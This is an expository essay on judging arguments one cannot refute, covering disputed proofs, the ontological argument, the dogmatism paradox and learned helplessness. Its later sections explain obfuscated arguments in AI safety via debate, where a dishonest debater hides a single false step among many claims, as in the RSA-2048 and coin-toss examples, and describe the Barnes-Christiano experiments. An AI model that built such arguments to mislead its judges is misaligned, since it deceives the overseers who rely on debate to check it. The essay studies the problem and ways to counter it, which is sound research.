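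Because Scholze and Stix named the corollary they dispute, an outsider can concentrate on one inference instead of searching 500 pages for an unknown error. Mochizuki can also answer a specific charge, which Voevodsky could not do in 1998. But the two sides disagree about what the step means, so an outsider still has to learn much of the theory before judging whether Scholze and Stix's simplification is fair. If their objection is correct, the conjecture itself remains open.

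In 2025, Mochizuki supported translating his theory into Lean. A successful translation would be strong evidence for him if it stated the definitions and the theorem correctly. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because his supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory, much as he says of Scholze and Stix.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Experiments on much shorter arguments give some idea of how mathematicians check proofs. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them about their methods. They sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of a doubtful claim, but at other times they relied on informal reasoning or tried examples. Their approach also depended on the subject and on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written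 the proof.

Trying examples can quickly expose a false claim, but it can also make one look true. A reader who tries only cases where two diagrams are connected would find nothing wrong with Kapranov and Voevodsky's sentence. Eight people are too few to show how common each method is, and people thinking aloud for a researcher may read more carefully than they usually do.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested the influence of reputation in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. In some situations, both students and research mathematicians found an argument more persuasive with an expert's name attached than when it was anonymous. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that the name mattered only when readers were already uncertain about the argument. This fits Voevodsky's account, since readers are most likely to be uncertain about an argument that is hard to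 check.

Mathematicians can also disagree about a proof that is easy to read. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

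The researchers then showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. Some may have understood the objection but regarded the missing detail as something an author can leave out.

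## The ontological argument and the right to reject what one cannot refute

Simpson's sphere showed that Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false, so their proof had to contain a mistake. The *ontological argument* is harder to deal with, because nobody has a counterexample to its conclusion. It is an attempt to prove by reasoning alone that God exists. Most philosophers think it fails, but after more than 900 years they still disagree about which step is wrong.

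### Anselm's argument and the perfect island

Anselm of Canterbury gave the first version in his *Proslogion* of 1078. He described God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived, or, for short, the greatest conceivable being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* sets out his reasoning in seven lines. In simpler words, they are:

1. A person who hears the words "the greatest conceivable being" understands them.
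2. Whatever a person understands exists in that person's mind.
3. So the greatest conceivable being exists in the mind.
4. If it exists in the mind, we can conceive of it as existing in reality too.
5. It is greater if it exists in reality than if it exists only in the mind.
6. Nobody can conceive of anything greater than the greatest conceivable being.
7. So the greatest conceivable being exists in reality.

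The last line is meant to follow by contradiction. If the being existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality, but this is impossible by line 6.

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, soon wrote a reply. *In Behalf of the Fool* contains both his objections and Anselm's answer. Gaunilo imagines a lost island with more riches than any known country. Anyone who hears the island described understands the description, so it exists in the mind. It would be more excellent if it existed in reality too. Therefore it must exist, since otherwise any real country would be more excellent than the most excellent island. Gaunilo says that if a man tried to prove the island's existence to him this way, he would think the man was joking, or else he would not know which of them was the greater fool.

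Replacing "being" with "island" throughout the seven lines gives a proof that the island exists. This is a parallel argument of the kind Juthe describes, so Anselm's defender has to find a relevant difference, such as a premise that is true of the being but false of the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines the premises and finds no difference that an unbeliever has reason to accept.

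Gaunilo's island objection is a reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't show which line is wrong. Critics who blame line 2 and critics who blame line 5 can both use it. Gaunilo also objected to particular steps, saying that if understanding a description put the thing described in the mind, every unreal thing would be there too, and that he had never granted that the being was greater than real things. But a reader can accept the island objection without accepting either of these.

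Gaunilo also believed in God. He praised the rest of Anselm's book but thought its opening needed better arguments. He rejected the proof because the same reasoning would prove something absurd, not because he thought its conclusion was false.

Anselm answered that if anyone could find another thing to which his reasoning applied, he would give that person the lost island, "not to be lost again". He also argued that the two cases differ because anything that could exist but doesn't would need a beginning in order to exist, and the greatest conceivable being, unlike an island, cannot have one. But the seven lines include nothing about beginnings, so this reply defends a different argument from the one that the island example refutes.

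The modern philosopher Alvin Plantinga suggested another difference, which is that no island can be the greatest conceivable one because more palm trees would always improve it. According to the encyclopedia, too many palm trees would spoil an island. In any case, a critic can replace the island with something with a clear maximum, such as the highest conceivable score on a test.

### Critics who disagree about the flaw

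Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure the ontological argument is fallacious than to find the fallacy. His own opinion changed more than once. The essay *The Ontological Argument* quotes his recollection of going out to buy tobacco in 1894, throwing the tin in the air and exclaiming, "Great Scott, the ontological argument is sound." Landini (2009), in *Russell and the Ontological Argument*, reports that in "On Denoting" Russell treated Descartes's version as valid but question-begging, meaning that it assumed its conclusion. About 40 years after that paper, in *A History of Western Philosophy*, Russell judged the argument invalid.

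In the best-known diagnosis, Immanuel Kant held that "exists" doesn't describe a thing in the way that "large" or "wise" does. The encyclopedia article *Ontological Argument for the Existence of God* explains that a hundred real dollars are no more numerous than a hundred imagined ones. Saying that the dollars exist adds nothing to the idea of them, and only tells us that something in the world matches the idea. If Kant is right, existence can't make a being greater, and line 5 is the bad step.

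Kant's diagnosis depends on a theory about existence that some philosophers reject. It also may not fit line 5, since a hundred real dollars are more useful than a hundred imagined ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Kant's objection and most of its rivals need more controversial assumptions than an unbeliever needs to reject the argument.

In 2004 the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican claimed to have found the one fatal flaw without any deep theory. As Oppy explains in *More than One Flaw*, Millican restated the argument in terms of "natures", which are descriptions that something in reality may or may not fit. He then argued that "a nature than which no greater nature can be thought" is ambiguous:

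- It might mean the greatest nature that anything in reality actually has. The argument then succeeds, but it proves only that something has the greatest nature that anything has.
- It might mean a nature so great in fact that nobody can think of a greater one. On Millican's view, there is such a nature only if God exists, so the argument assumes its conclusion.
- It might mean a nature that people can *think of* as supremely great. Then there is no contradiction if the nature is less great in fact, and line 7 doesn't follow.

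A fictional billionaire is an example of the last reading. Readers can imagine her as the richest person in the world, but she has less money than any real shopkeeper. These claims don't contradict each other, because her wealth is only imagined.

Graham Oppy agrees that the argument fails and that simple ambiguities are enough to show this. But he thinks Millican rewrote the argument before refuting it, since Anselm wrote about one thing that exists both in the mind and in reality. He also thinks Millican's objection doesn't apply to many other versions. One of them starts from the premise "I conceive of a being than which no greater can be conceived", which can be true even if there is no such being, just as people can conceive of Santa Claus.

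Nagasawa defended Anselm in *Millican on the Ontological Argument*, answering that the argument does not need the principle about the superiority of existence that Millican had found in it. Millican replied in *Ontological Arguments and the Superiority of Existence* that the flaw was still a fairly shallow ambiguity. *That Anselm's God Exists and Gaunilo's Island Does Not* (2019) also defends Anselm against Gaunilo's island objection. On its reading, Anselm's proof has three stages and works only for God, so critics who apply just the first stage to an island have changed the argument. Few philosophers accept such defenses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even most theists agree that no known ontological argument gives an unbeliever good reason to become a theist.

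People disagree about the flaw partly because Anselm doesn't say precisely what he means by "greater" or by existing "in the mind". With one set of definitions line 2 may be false, and with another line 7 may not follow. So, unlike the 1991 theorem, the argument may have no single bad step. The island parody avoids this difficulty because a critic can change it to fit whichever version of the argument the defender chooses.

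### Running an argument backwards

A reader who has good evidence against a conclusion doesn't need a parallel argument, because that evidence already counts against the steps taken together.

The philosopher G. E. Moore used this reasoning against skeptics. In lectures in 1910–11, he considered two of Hume's principles that, if true, meant he could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore replied that he did know it, so at least one of the principles had to be false, and he did not need to say which.

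Moore's opponents can object that he assumes what they dispute. But the skeptic assumes something too, and both sides agree that if the skeptic's principles are true, Moore doesn't know that the pencil exists. Moore asked which was more certain, the principles or his knowledge of the pencil. He thought that an abstract principle about knowledge, however convincing it looked, could hardly be more certain than the existence of a pencil in plain sight.

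Suppose an argument has ten steps, each of which seems 95% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the steps entail the conclusion, the conclusion must be at least that likely. But a reader who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false has to put the chance that all ten steps are right at 1% or less.

This means the reader must doubt some steps that look fine on their own. The chance that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of each step's chance of being wrong. With ten steps at 5% each, that sum is only 50%, but the reader needs to be at least 99% sure that some step is wrong. The average doubt per step must therefore be at least 9.9%, whether or not the steps are independent. With five steps, it must be almost 20%. Rejecting a short argument therefore requires serious doubt about at least one step, while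 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject a 100-step argument.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which opinion the reader should change. A reader who can't doubt any of the ten steps could instead raise his estimate of the conclusion's probability from 1% to 60%. Moore's method supports rejecting a step only when the evidence against the conclusion is stronger than the evidence for the steps.

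A modern version of the ontological argument starts from the premise that God possibly exists. Its second premise is that if God exists, God exists *necessarily*, meaning that God could not have failed to exist. In a standard logic of possibility, it follows that God exists. But an atheist can replace the first premise with the premise that God possibly does *not* exist, and prove just as validly that God's existence is impossible.

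Everyone can see which premise is in dispute here, but that doesn't settle the dispute. A theist and an atheist can each use Moore's method on the other's argument, while an undecided reader has no reason to prefer either. Plantinga, who defended a version of the argument, conceded that it might not prove its conclusion. He claimed only that accepting the conclusion is rational because accepting the premise is. But a reader who thinks it irrational to believe in God will probably think it irrational to accept the premise too.

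### Fantl's case for holding on to knowledge

Moore defended beliefs that almost nobody doubts. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), extends this kind of confidence to controversial subjects, such as whether psychic phenomena exist. He argues that people sometimes know an argument against their view is misleading even after they have studied it, found each step compelling and failed to find a flaw.

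According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl holds that being open-minded toward an argument requires a willingness to be significantly persuaded by it after spending a good deal of time on it, finding its steps compelling and failing to locate a flaw. He thinks people should not be willing to be persuaded in this way when they know the argument is misleading. He also thinks they should sometimes refuse to discuss such an argument, since pretending to consider it may be manipulative or may not work.

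His most surprising claim is that a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. This makes some sense, because an amateur who finds no flaw in an argument would probably have found none even if it were flawed. Suppose an amateur and an expert both initially give an argument a 1% chance of being sound. When an argument is flawed, the amateur finds a flaw 5% of the time and the expert 80% of the time. If neither finds one, the amateur should raise the chance that the argument is sound to only about 1.05%, while the expert should raise it to about 4.8%.

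The example assumes that the amateur was entitled to be 99% sure in the first place. That is reasonable if the confidence comes from ordinary experience or the settled opinion of a whole field, but less so if it comes from the amateur's own judgment of technical evidence that he or she could not understand properly. An amateur who relies on experts also has a problem when the counterargument comes from one of them.

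Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to retain knowledge while dismissing counterarguments, and asks whether there is a better account of open-mindedness than Fantl's. Fantl defends his position on both points in his *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, published with replies to critics. He also replies to Miriam Schleifer McCormick about how hard it may be to help people change their minds while letting them see that one regards them from a detached, "objective" point of view.

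Fantl's case is persuasive if the person knows the truth. But people who are mistaken usually think they know it too, and his rule gives them no way to find out they are wrong.

### The paradox of dogmatism

An older puzzle shows how far this reasoning could go. Rodrigo Borges traces it to a lecture that Saul Kripke gave in Cambridge in 1972. Gilbert Harman discussed it in print in 1973, and Kripke published his own version in 2011. The argument is short:

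1. If I know something, it is true.
2. So any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, and is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So once I know something, I should disregard all future evidence against it.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would permit people to ignore any evidence they disliked, as long as it counted against something they had once known. Most readers reject the conclusion before they can say what is wrong with the argument, so the paradox is an example of the problem Fantl describes.

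Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a woman knows that her brother is in Lisbon because he phoned from there this morning. A neighbor then tells her he just saw her brother in the local supermarket. Even if the neighbor is mistaken, she may no longer have good enough reason to be sure that her brother is in Lisbon. If she no longer knows where her brother is, she doesn't know that the neighbor's report is misleading, so she can't use her earlier knowledge to dismiss it.

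Kripke was also concerned with decisions people make in advance. The woman could resolve this morning, while she still knows her brother is not at home, to ignore anyone who says he is. Harman's answer explains why she might lose her knowledge later, but not what is wrong with making the resolution now. Other philosophers reject step 2, denying that knowing a fact always puts someone in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading.

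If someone holds each of 1,000 beliefs with 99% confidence, and that confidence is accurate, about ten of the beliefs are false, but the person can't tell which. Resolving to ignore all contrary evidence would protect the roughly 990 true beliefs, but it would also make the mistakes permanent.

Michael Veber, writing in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, treats the paradox as a question about how to conduct an inquiry and recommends "following the argument wherever it leads". That policy would keep the ten mistakes open to correction, but a reader who can't tell a good argument from a bad one may end up following whoever argued last.

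### Refusing to be moved by clever arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) described being that kind of reader. A friend in business had complained that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that this skill would be dangerous for most people. As a young man, he had found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another.

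Alexander concluded that he should not let arguments change his mind on subjects where false arguments sound as good to him as true ones. Probability theory supports this. Suppose a conclusion has a 1% chance of being true before he hears a convincing argument for it. If true and false conclusions are equally likely to come with such an argument, the chance stays at 1%. If true conclusions are twice as likely to come with one, it rises to about 2%. Even if they are ten times as likely, it rises to only about 9%.

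This policy protects people from swindlers and brilliant cranks, but it also leads them to reject surprising truths. Alexander acknowledged this drawback and was glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because those people discover when a basic assumption is wrong.

The policy would block some truths, such as the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door that has no prize and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, since it wins whenever the first choice was wrong. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in 1990, thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to say she was mistaken. They reasoned that with two doors still closed, each must have an even chance of hiding the prize.

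A reader who can't find the mistake in that reasoning can play the game. Suppose the reader starts 99% sure that switching wins half the time, and gives the remaining 1% to vos Savant's answer. If switching then wins 67 games out of 100, the reader should be about 79% sure that she is right, and after another 100 games with the same result, more than 99.9% sure. Vos Savant asked school classes to try the experiment, and their results supported her.

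Observation works well here because it doesn't depend on any step of either argument. Other proofs of the same conclusion can help for the same reason. According to John Aubrey, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes swore that the Pythagorean theorem was impossible when he first read it in Euclid, then followed the proof back through earlier theorems until it convinced him. A reader who couldn't follow Euclid could still rely on the theorem, because mathematicians have proved it in many ways and a mistake in one proof would not invalidate all the others.

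A good track record is also evidence. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Its return gave people who could not follow the calculations a new reason to trust similar ones. A reputation for being clever or for winning arguments is much weaker evidence, since a crank can have one too.

One piece of independent evidence may not be enough to justify accepting a surprising conclusion. Suppose a reader meets 1,000 arguments for surprising conclusions and can't fault any of them, but only 20 of the conclusions are true. The reader would make 980 mistakes by accepting them all and 20 by rejecting them all. If an independent check passes 90% of the true conclusions and 5% of the false ones, 18 true and 49 false ones will pass, so most of those that pass are still false. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave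 about 16 true conclusions and two or three false ones.

Little evidence of this kind is available for the ontological argument. No experiment tests its conclusion, and a reader who accepts another proof of God's existence doesn't need Anselm's. Arguments from definition have a poor track record, since nobody has discovered an island or a planet by thinking about its definition, though Anselm's defenders say that God is the one exception. A reader can reasonably reject Anselm's argument because of Gaunilo's parallel argument for a perfect island, without knowing which of Anselm's steps is wrong. But the failure of Anselm's argument is not evidence against God's existence, and Gaunilo did not treat it as such.

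## Arguments built so that even their author cannot find the false step

Philosophers disagree about where Anselm's argument fails, partly because its terms are vague. An author can also write an argument in which every claim is clear and everyone agrees that exactly one is false, but nobody, including the author, can tell which.

Barnes and Christiano give one example about prime numbers and another in formal logic. Both depend on *decomposition*, which means splitting a claim into smaller claims that together are supposed to imply it.

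### Proving that 221 is not prime

A prime number has no factors except 1 and itself. Fermat's little theorem makes it possible to prove that 221 is not prime without finding any of its factors. The theorem implies that if p is an odd prime, 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So if 221 were prime, 2^220 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 221.

The number 2^220 has 67 digits, but anyone can do the calculation by hand by keeping only the remainders:

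- 2^8 is 256, which leaves 35.
- 2^16 is 2^8 × 2^8, so it leaves the same remainder as 35 × 35 = 1,225, which is 120.
- 2^24 is 2^16 × 2^8, so it leaves the same remainder as 120 × 35 = 4,200, which is 1.
- 2^216 is the ninth power of 2^24, so it also leaves 1.
- 2^220 is 2^216 × 2^4, so it leaves 16.

The remainder is 16 instead of 1, so 221 is not prime.

Now suppose that an author wants to argue that 221 is prime. If a number is not prime, it must have a factor (other than 1) no larger than its square root, and the square root of 221 is just under 15. The author therefore makes four claims:

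1. 221 has no factor from 2 to 5.
2. 221 has no factor from 6 to 8.
3. 221 has no factor from 9 to 11.
4. 221 has no factor from 12 to 14.

If all four claims were true, 221 would be prime. A critic who has calculated the remainder knows that at least one claim is false, but a remainder of 16 does not show which of the four ranges contains a factor. This hardly matters for such a small number, because a few divisions show that 221 is 13 × 17, so the fourth claim is false.

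### The same argument about a 617-digit number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a computer security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and much internet encryption relies on numbers like it. A computer can work out the remainder for RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second, because the calculation takes only about 2,000 squarings.

In the remainder test, a remainder other than 1 always proves that a number is not prime, but some numbers that are not prime also leave a remainder of 1. For example, 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 341, although 341 is 11 × 31. Programmers therefore use a stronger version, the Miller–Rabin test, which repeats a similar calculation with different starting numbers.

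An author who claims that RSA-2048 is prime can again divide the numbers up to its square root into four ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Exactly one claim is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies below the square root. This time, nobody can try all the divisions. If the critic challenges one range, the author can divide it into smaller ranges and make the same claim about each. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of the argument. Both sides can run a primality test and be confident that a factor exists, but neither can efficiently find the range that contains it.

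A critic who could always pick the false claim could factor the number. Each correct choice between two halves of a range would halve the remaining candidates, and about 1,024 choices would leave only the factor. Knowing roughly where the factor lies helps little. If both primes have 1,024 binary digits, as is usual for a number of this kind, the smaller one must lie between about 1.40 × 10^308 and 1.59 × 10^308. That rules out almost nine-tenths of the range but saves only about three of the 1,024 choices.

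No known practical method can factor RSA-2048 on ordinary computers. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, a smaller challenge number with 862 bits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), this took the equivalent of one graphics chip running for about 4,900 days. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that RSA-2048 would take roughly 10 billion times as much computation, which would keep a million such chips busy for more than 100,000 years. The record rose to 896 bits later the same month, but *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, still rates RSA-2048 as about 35 billion times harder to factor.

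In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency began a review, but Hindustan Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) noted that no AI lab had publicly claimed to have done it. Some people expected a forthcoming Anthropic paper to describe the method, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the paper covered other kinds of encryption.

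A Google paper from the same month does concern factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes it as a proof, written by an AI system, that factoring takes less time than mathematicians could previously guarantee. If correct, the proof brings the guarantee closer to the speed that mathematicians already expect from the best existing method. It doesn't provide a practical way to factor RSA-2048.

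If someone factored RSA-2048, anyone could confirm the result by multiplying the two primes, and the false range would be obvious. The author could then make the same argument about a longer number. Only a method that stayed fast as numbers grew would prevent this, and even a method that is fast in theory might be too slow in practice. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a method whose work grows as the tenth power of the number of bits. Theorists would call it efficient, but a computer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 41 million years to factor RSA-2048 with it.

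### Building the argument from coin tosses

The factor example relies on the special fact that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The formal logic example needs only some statements that neither side knows to be true or false.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup before anybody sees how it landed. An author who wants to prove that 221 is prime makes two claims:

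1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, 221 is prime.

The claims "the coin shows heads" and "if the coin shows heads, then 221 is prime" together imply that 221 is prime, which is false because 221 is 13 × 17. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin shows heads, the second claim is false. If it shows tails, the first claim is false and the second counts as true. Exactly one claim is false, each is equally likely to be the false one, and the author knows no more than the critic about which one it is.

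Barnes and Christiano write this in symbols. Let F be the false conclusion and A a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The author claims A and A ⇒ F, where the arrow means "implies". The author then splits each of these into two further claims, using two new statements, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true and are independent of A. A second and a third covered coin would do. In place of A, the author now claims:

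1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

In place of A ⇒ F, the author claims:

3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two claims together imply A, and the last two imply A ⇒ F, so all four together still imply F. Since F is false, the truth of the four claims depends only on A, B and C:

| A | B | C | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
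| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

In the third row, for example, B is true and A is false, so claim 1 is false. Claim 2 is true because its "if" part is false. Claims 3 and 4 both end in A ⇒ F, which is true because A is false, so they are true too.

Each row has a probability of one quarter. So exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.

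Claims 1 and 2 take a complicated form so that whenever A is true, both of the claims that support it are true too. If the author instead supported A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, B might be false even when A is true, which would add a second false claim to the argument. With four claims, this simpler method gives two false ones half the time. After ten rounds of splitting, about a third of the claims would be false on average, and a critic who checked a few at random would soon find one.

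The author can keep splitting this way, using a new statement for each split. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. The ten rounds use 1,023 covered coins, but a critic who could see the right ten would find the false claim. The first coin shows which half of the claims contains it, the next shows which quarter, and each later coin halves the remaining claims again. The same halving method finds the bad line in a long schoolbook proof. It fails here because the author has chosen questions that nobody present can answer. A critic who has to guess all ten has one chance in 1,024 of finding the false claim.

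The author has to choose these statements carefully. If the critic has reason to think that A is 90% likely to be true, there is a 90% chance that the false claim is claim 3 or claim 4, and the critic can concentrate on those. An author who knows about as much as the critic can avoid this by choosing statements that he or she is unsure about.

The argument also takes little work to make. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano had in mind, each round continues with only one claim from the round before, so the author doesn't have to write out every claim. In twenty rounds, the author writes 40 claims, although the full argument has more than a million.

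### Questioning an author who doesn't know where the flaw is

An author who uses coin tosses does not know where the flaw is, unlike Yee and Wagner, who knew where they had planted the bugs in Pvote. Even a perfect lie detector would not help the critic choose between the 1,024 claims, because the author can truthfully call each one about 99.9% likely to be true.

The author is still being dishonest about the conclusion. A critic could ask, "Do you believe that 221 is prime?" or "Why did you bring a coin into this?", and a truthful answer to either question would reveal the dishonesty. But the method also works for an author who doesn't know whether the conclusion is true and has only been told to defend it. Such an author could honestly answer "I don't know" to the first question. Even a full confession would not identify the false claim. It would only confirm that the argument is worthless,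 which the critic already knew.

A critic can describe the problem exactly without finding the false step. In the case of 221, a critic who hasn't tried any divisions can say, "If you are right about the first three ranges, you are certainly wrong about the fourth." This is true, but the critic could say the same about any other range. Barnes and Christiano asked debaters to give conditional answers like this one. If a critic gives two claims a 50% chance each, a listener may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, even though the critic knows they can't both be. Conditional answers prevent that misunderstanding, but the judge still doesn't know which claim is false.

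The author can also make the same complaint about the critic's argument. The critic's case that RSA-2048 is not prime relies on a proof that the primality test works, and the author can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, without saying where. Each side then accuses the other of an error it can't locate, and a few random checks will not show the judge which side is right. A judge who can check a large share of the steps hardly needs a debate, since both sides could write out their arguments in full and the judge could have every step checked.

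### Do these arguments give themselves away?

An obvious objection is that nobody would fall for such an argument. A coin under a cup has nothing to do with whether 221 is prime, and most people would reject the second claim immediately. The argument about RSA-2048 is less absurd, but a critic can still explain to a judge why it is suspicious.

The critic can point out that the two sides have set each other very different tasks. To answer the critic, the author has to find a mistake in the proof of the primality test. The proof of Fermat's theorem takes only a paragraph. Take an odd prime p and double each of the numbers from 1 to p − 1. No two of the results leave the same remainder on division by p, so the remainders are the original numbers in a different order. With p = 5, for example, doubling 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leave 2, 4, 1 and 3. The product of the doubled numbers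 therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of the originals, and it is also 2^(p − 1) times as large. Since p does not divide the original product, canceling it from both sides shows that 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p.

If that paragraph contained a mistake, a good mathematician would very probably find it. But to answer the author, the critic has to factor a 617-digit number, which nobody can do. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes likewise said that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than finding the factors.

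A failed search for a mistake is strong evidence that an argument is sound only if the search would probably have found a mistake that was there. Suppose a judge considers the two arguments separately and starts out 50% sure that each is sound. If a mathematician would find a mistake in the short proof 95% of the time, and finds none, the judge should be about 95% sure that the proof is sound. If the same mathematician looks for a factor of RSA-2048 and finds none, the judge should stay at 50%, because the search would almost certainly have failed whether or not there was a factor. Since the two conclusions contradict each other, the judge's confidence in the short proof is also a reason to reject the author's argument.

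The critic can also use a parallel argument, like Gaunilo's island, to show that the author's assurances are worthless, without having to find the false claim in the original argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate between AI systems, suggests making up a new number with known factors. On a small scale, the critic could multiply 11 by 19 to get 209 and ask the author about the same four ranges. If the author again claims that none of them contains a factor, the critic can produce 11. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the critic can still easily multiply two known primes, but the author has no practical way to find them.

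To avoid the trap, the author could say "I don't know" about the new number. The critic would then have to convince the judge that the two numbers are equally hard to factor, so an author who can't answer for one shouldn't be trusted about the other. For AI systems, the post suggests asking a fresh copy of the author that has not seen the debate, but that copy might still notice something different about the new number. The method also works only when the critic can create a new problem whose answer it knows. The post's counterexample is the "proof-of-work" puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, since even the person who sets such a puzzle may have no easy way to know the solution.

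Barnes and Christiano call the factor example "simplistic" and don't expect it to cause real trouble in a debate. The honest and dishonest arguments look very different, and a judge could refuse to accept arguments that depend on a problem as hard as factoring. They use the example because it makes the structure of the problem easy to see.

Factoring is also unusual because partial progress is hard to recognize. A comment under the 2024 post points out that for many questions, such as finding the best option in a long list, more work gradually produces better answers, so a judge could give the critic extra time and see whether the verdict changes. But a critic who has spent a year looking for a factor of RSA-2048 may have no partial result to show the judge. Another comment suggests that the author may often find it difficult to spread a small chance of error evenly over many claims, as the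 argument requires, and that judges might learn to recognize the subjects where it is easy.

A more convincing author would replace the coins with statements that seem relevant to the question. In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the author chooses a claim related to the subject that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is false. The author argues for that claim, argues that it supports the conclusion, and then repeats the process for each part. Barnes told Filan that the result need not look like cryptography and could just be a series of confusing claims about physics, the subject on which she and Christiano tested debaters.

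## Physics debates in which neither side could find the error

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while testing a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. In 2019 and 2020, when both worked at OpenAI, they and their colleagues had people who knew physics well argue for right and wrong answers in front of people who didn't. The debaters stood in for AI systems, which could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language. Researchers have since trained AI systems to debate each other.

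### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Once the systems have learned that honest answers win, people can ask them questions without holding a debate each time.

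Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

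A debate follows one line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else, so the judge relies on the debaters to have picked the points that matter most. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move in a professional game of Go can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. This method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

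A short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and also how many there are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

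The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can count the primes himself. An argument that RSA-2048 has no factors can be split in the same way, but neither side knows which half contains the factor. Irving and colleagues similarly noted that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. Every question in the logical construction with covered coins is of this kind.

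### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments of late 2019. They compare the problem to hiring a physicist when you know no physics. Paying for answers that look good to you encourages lazy and incorrect ones. The researchers wanted a procedure that would reward honesty more than dishonesty.

Their questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

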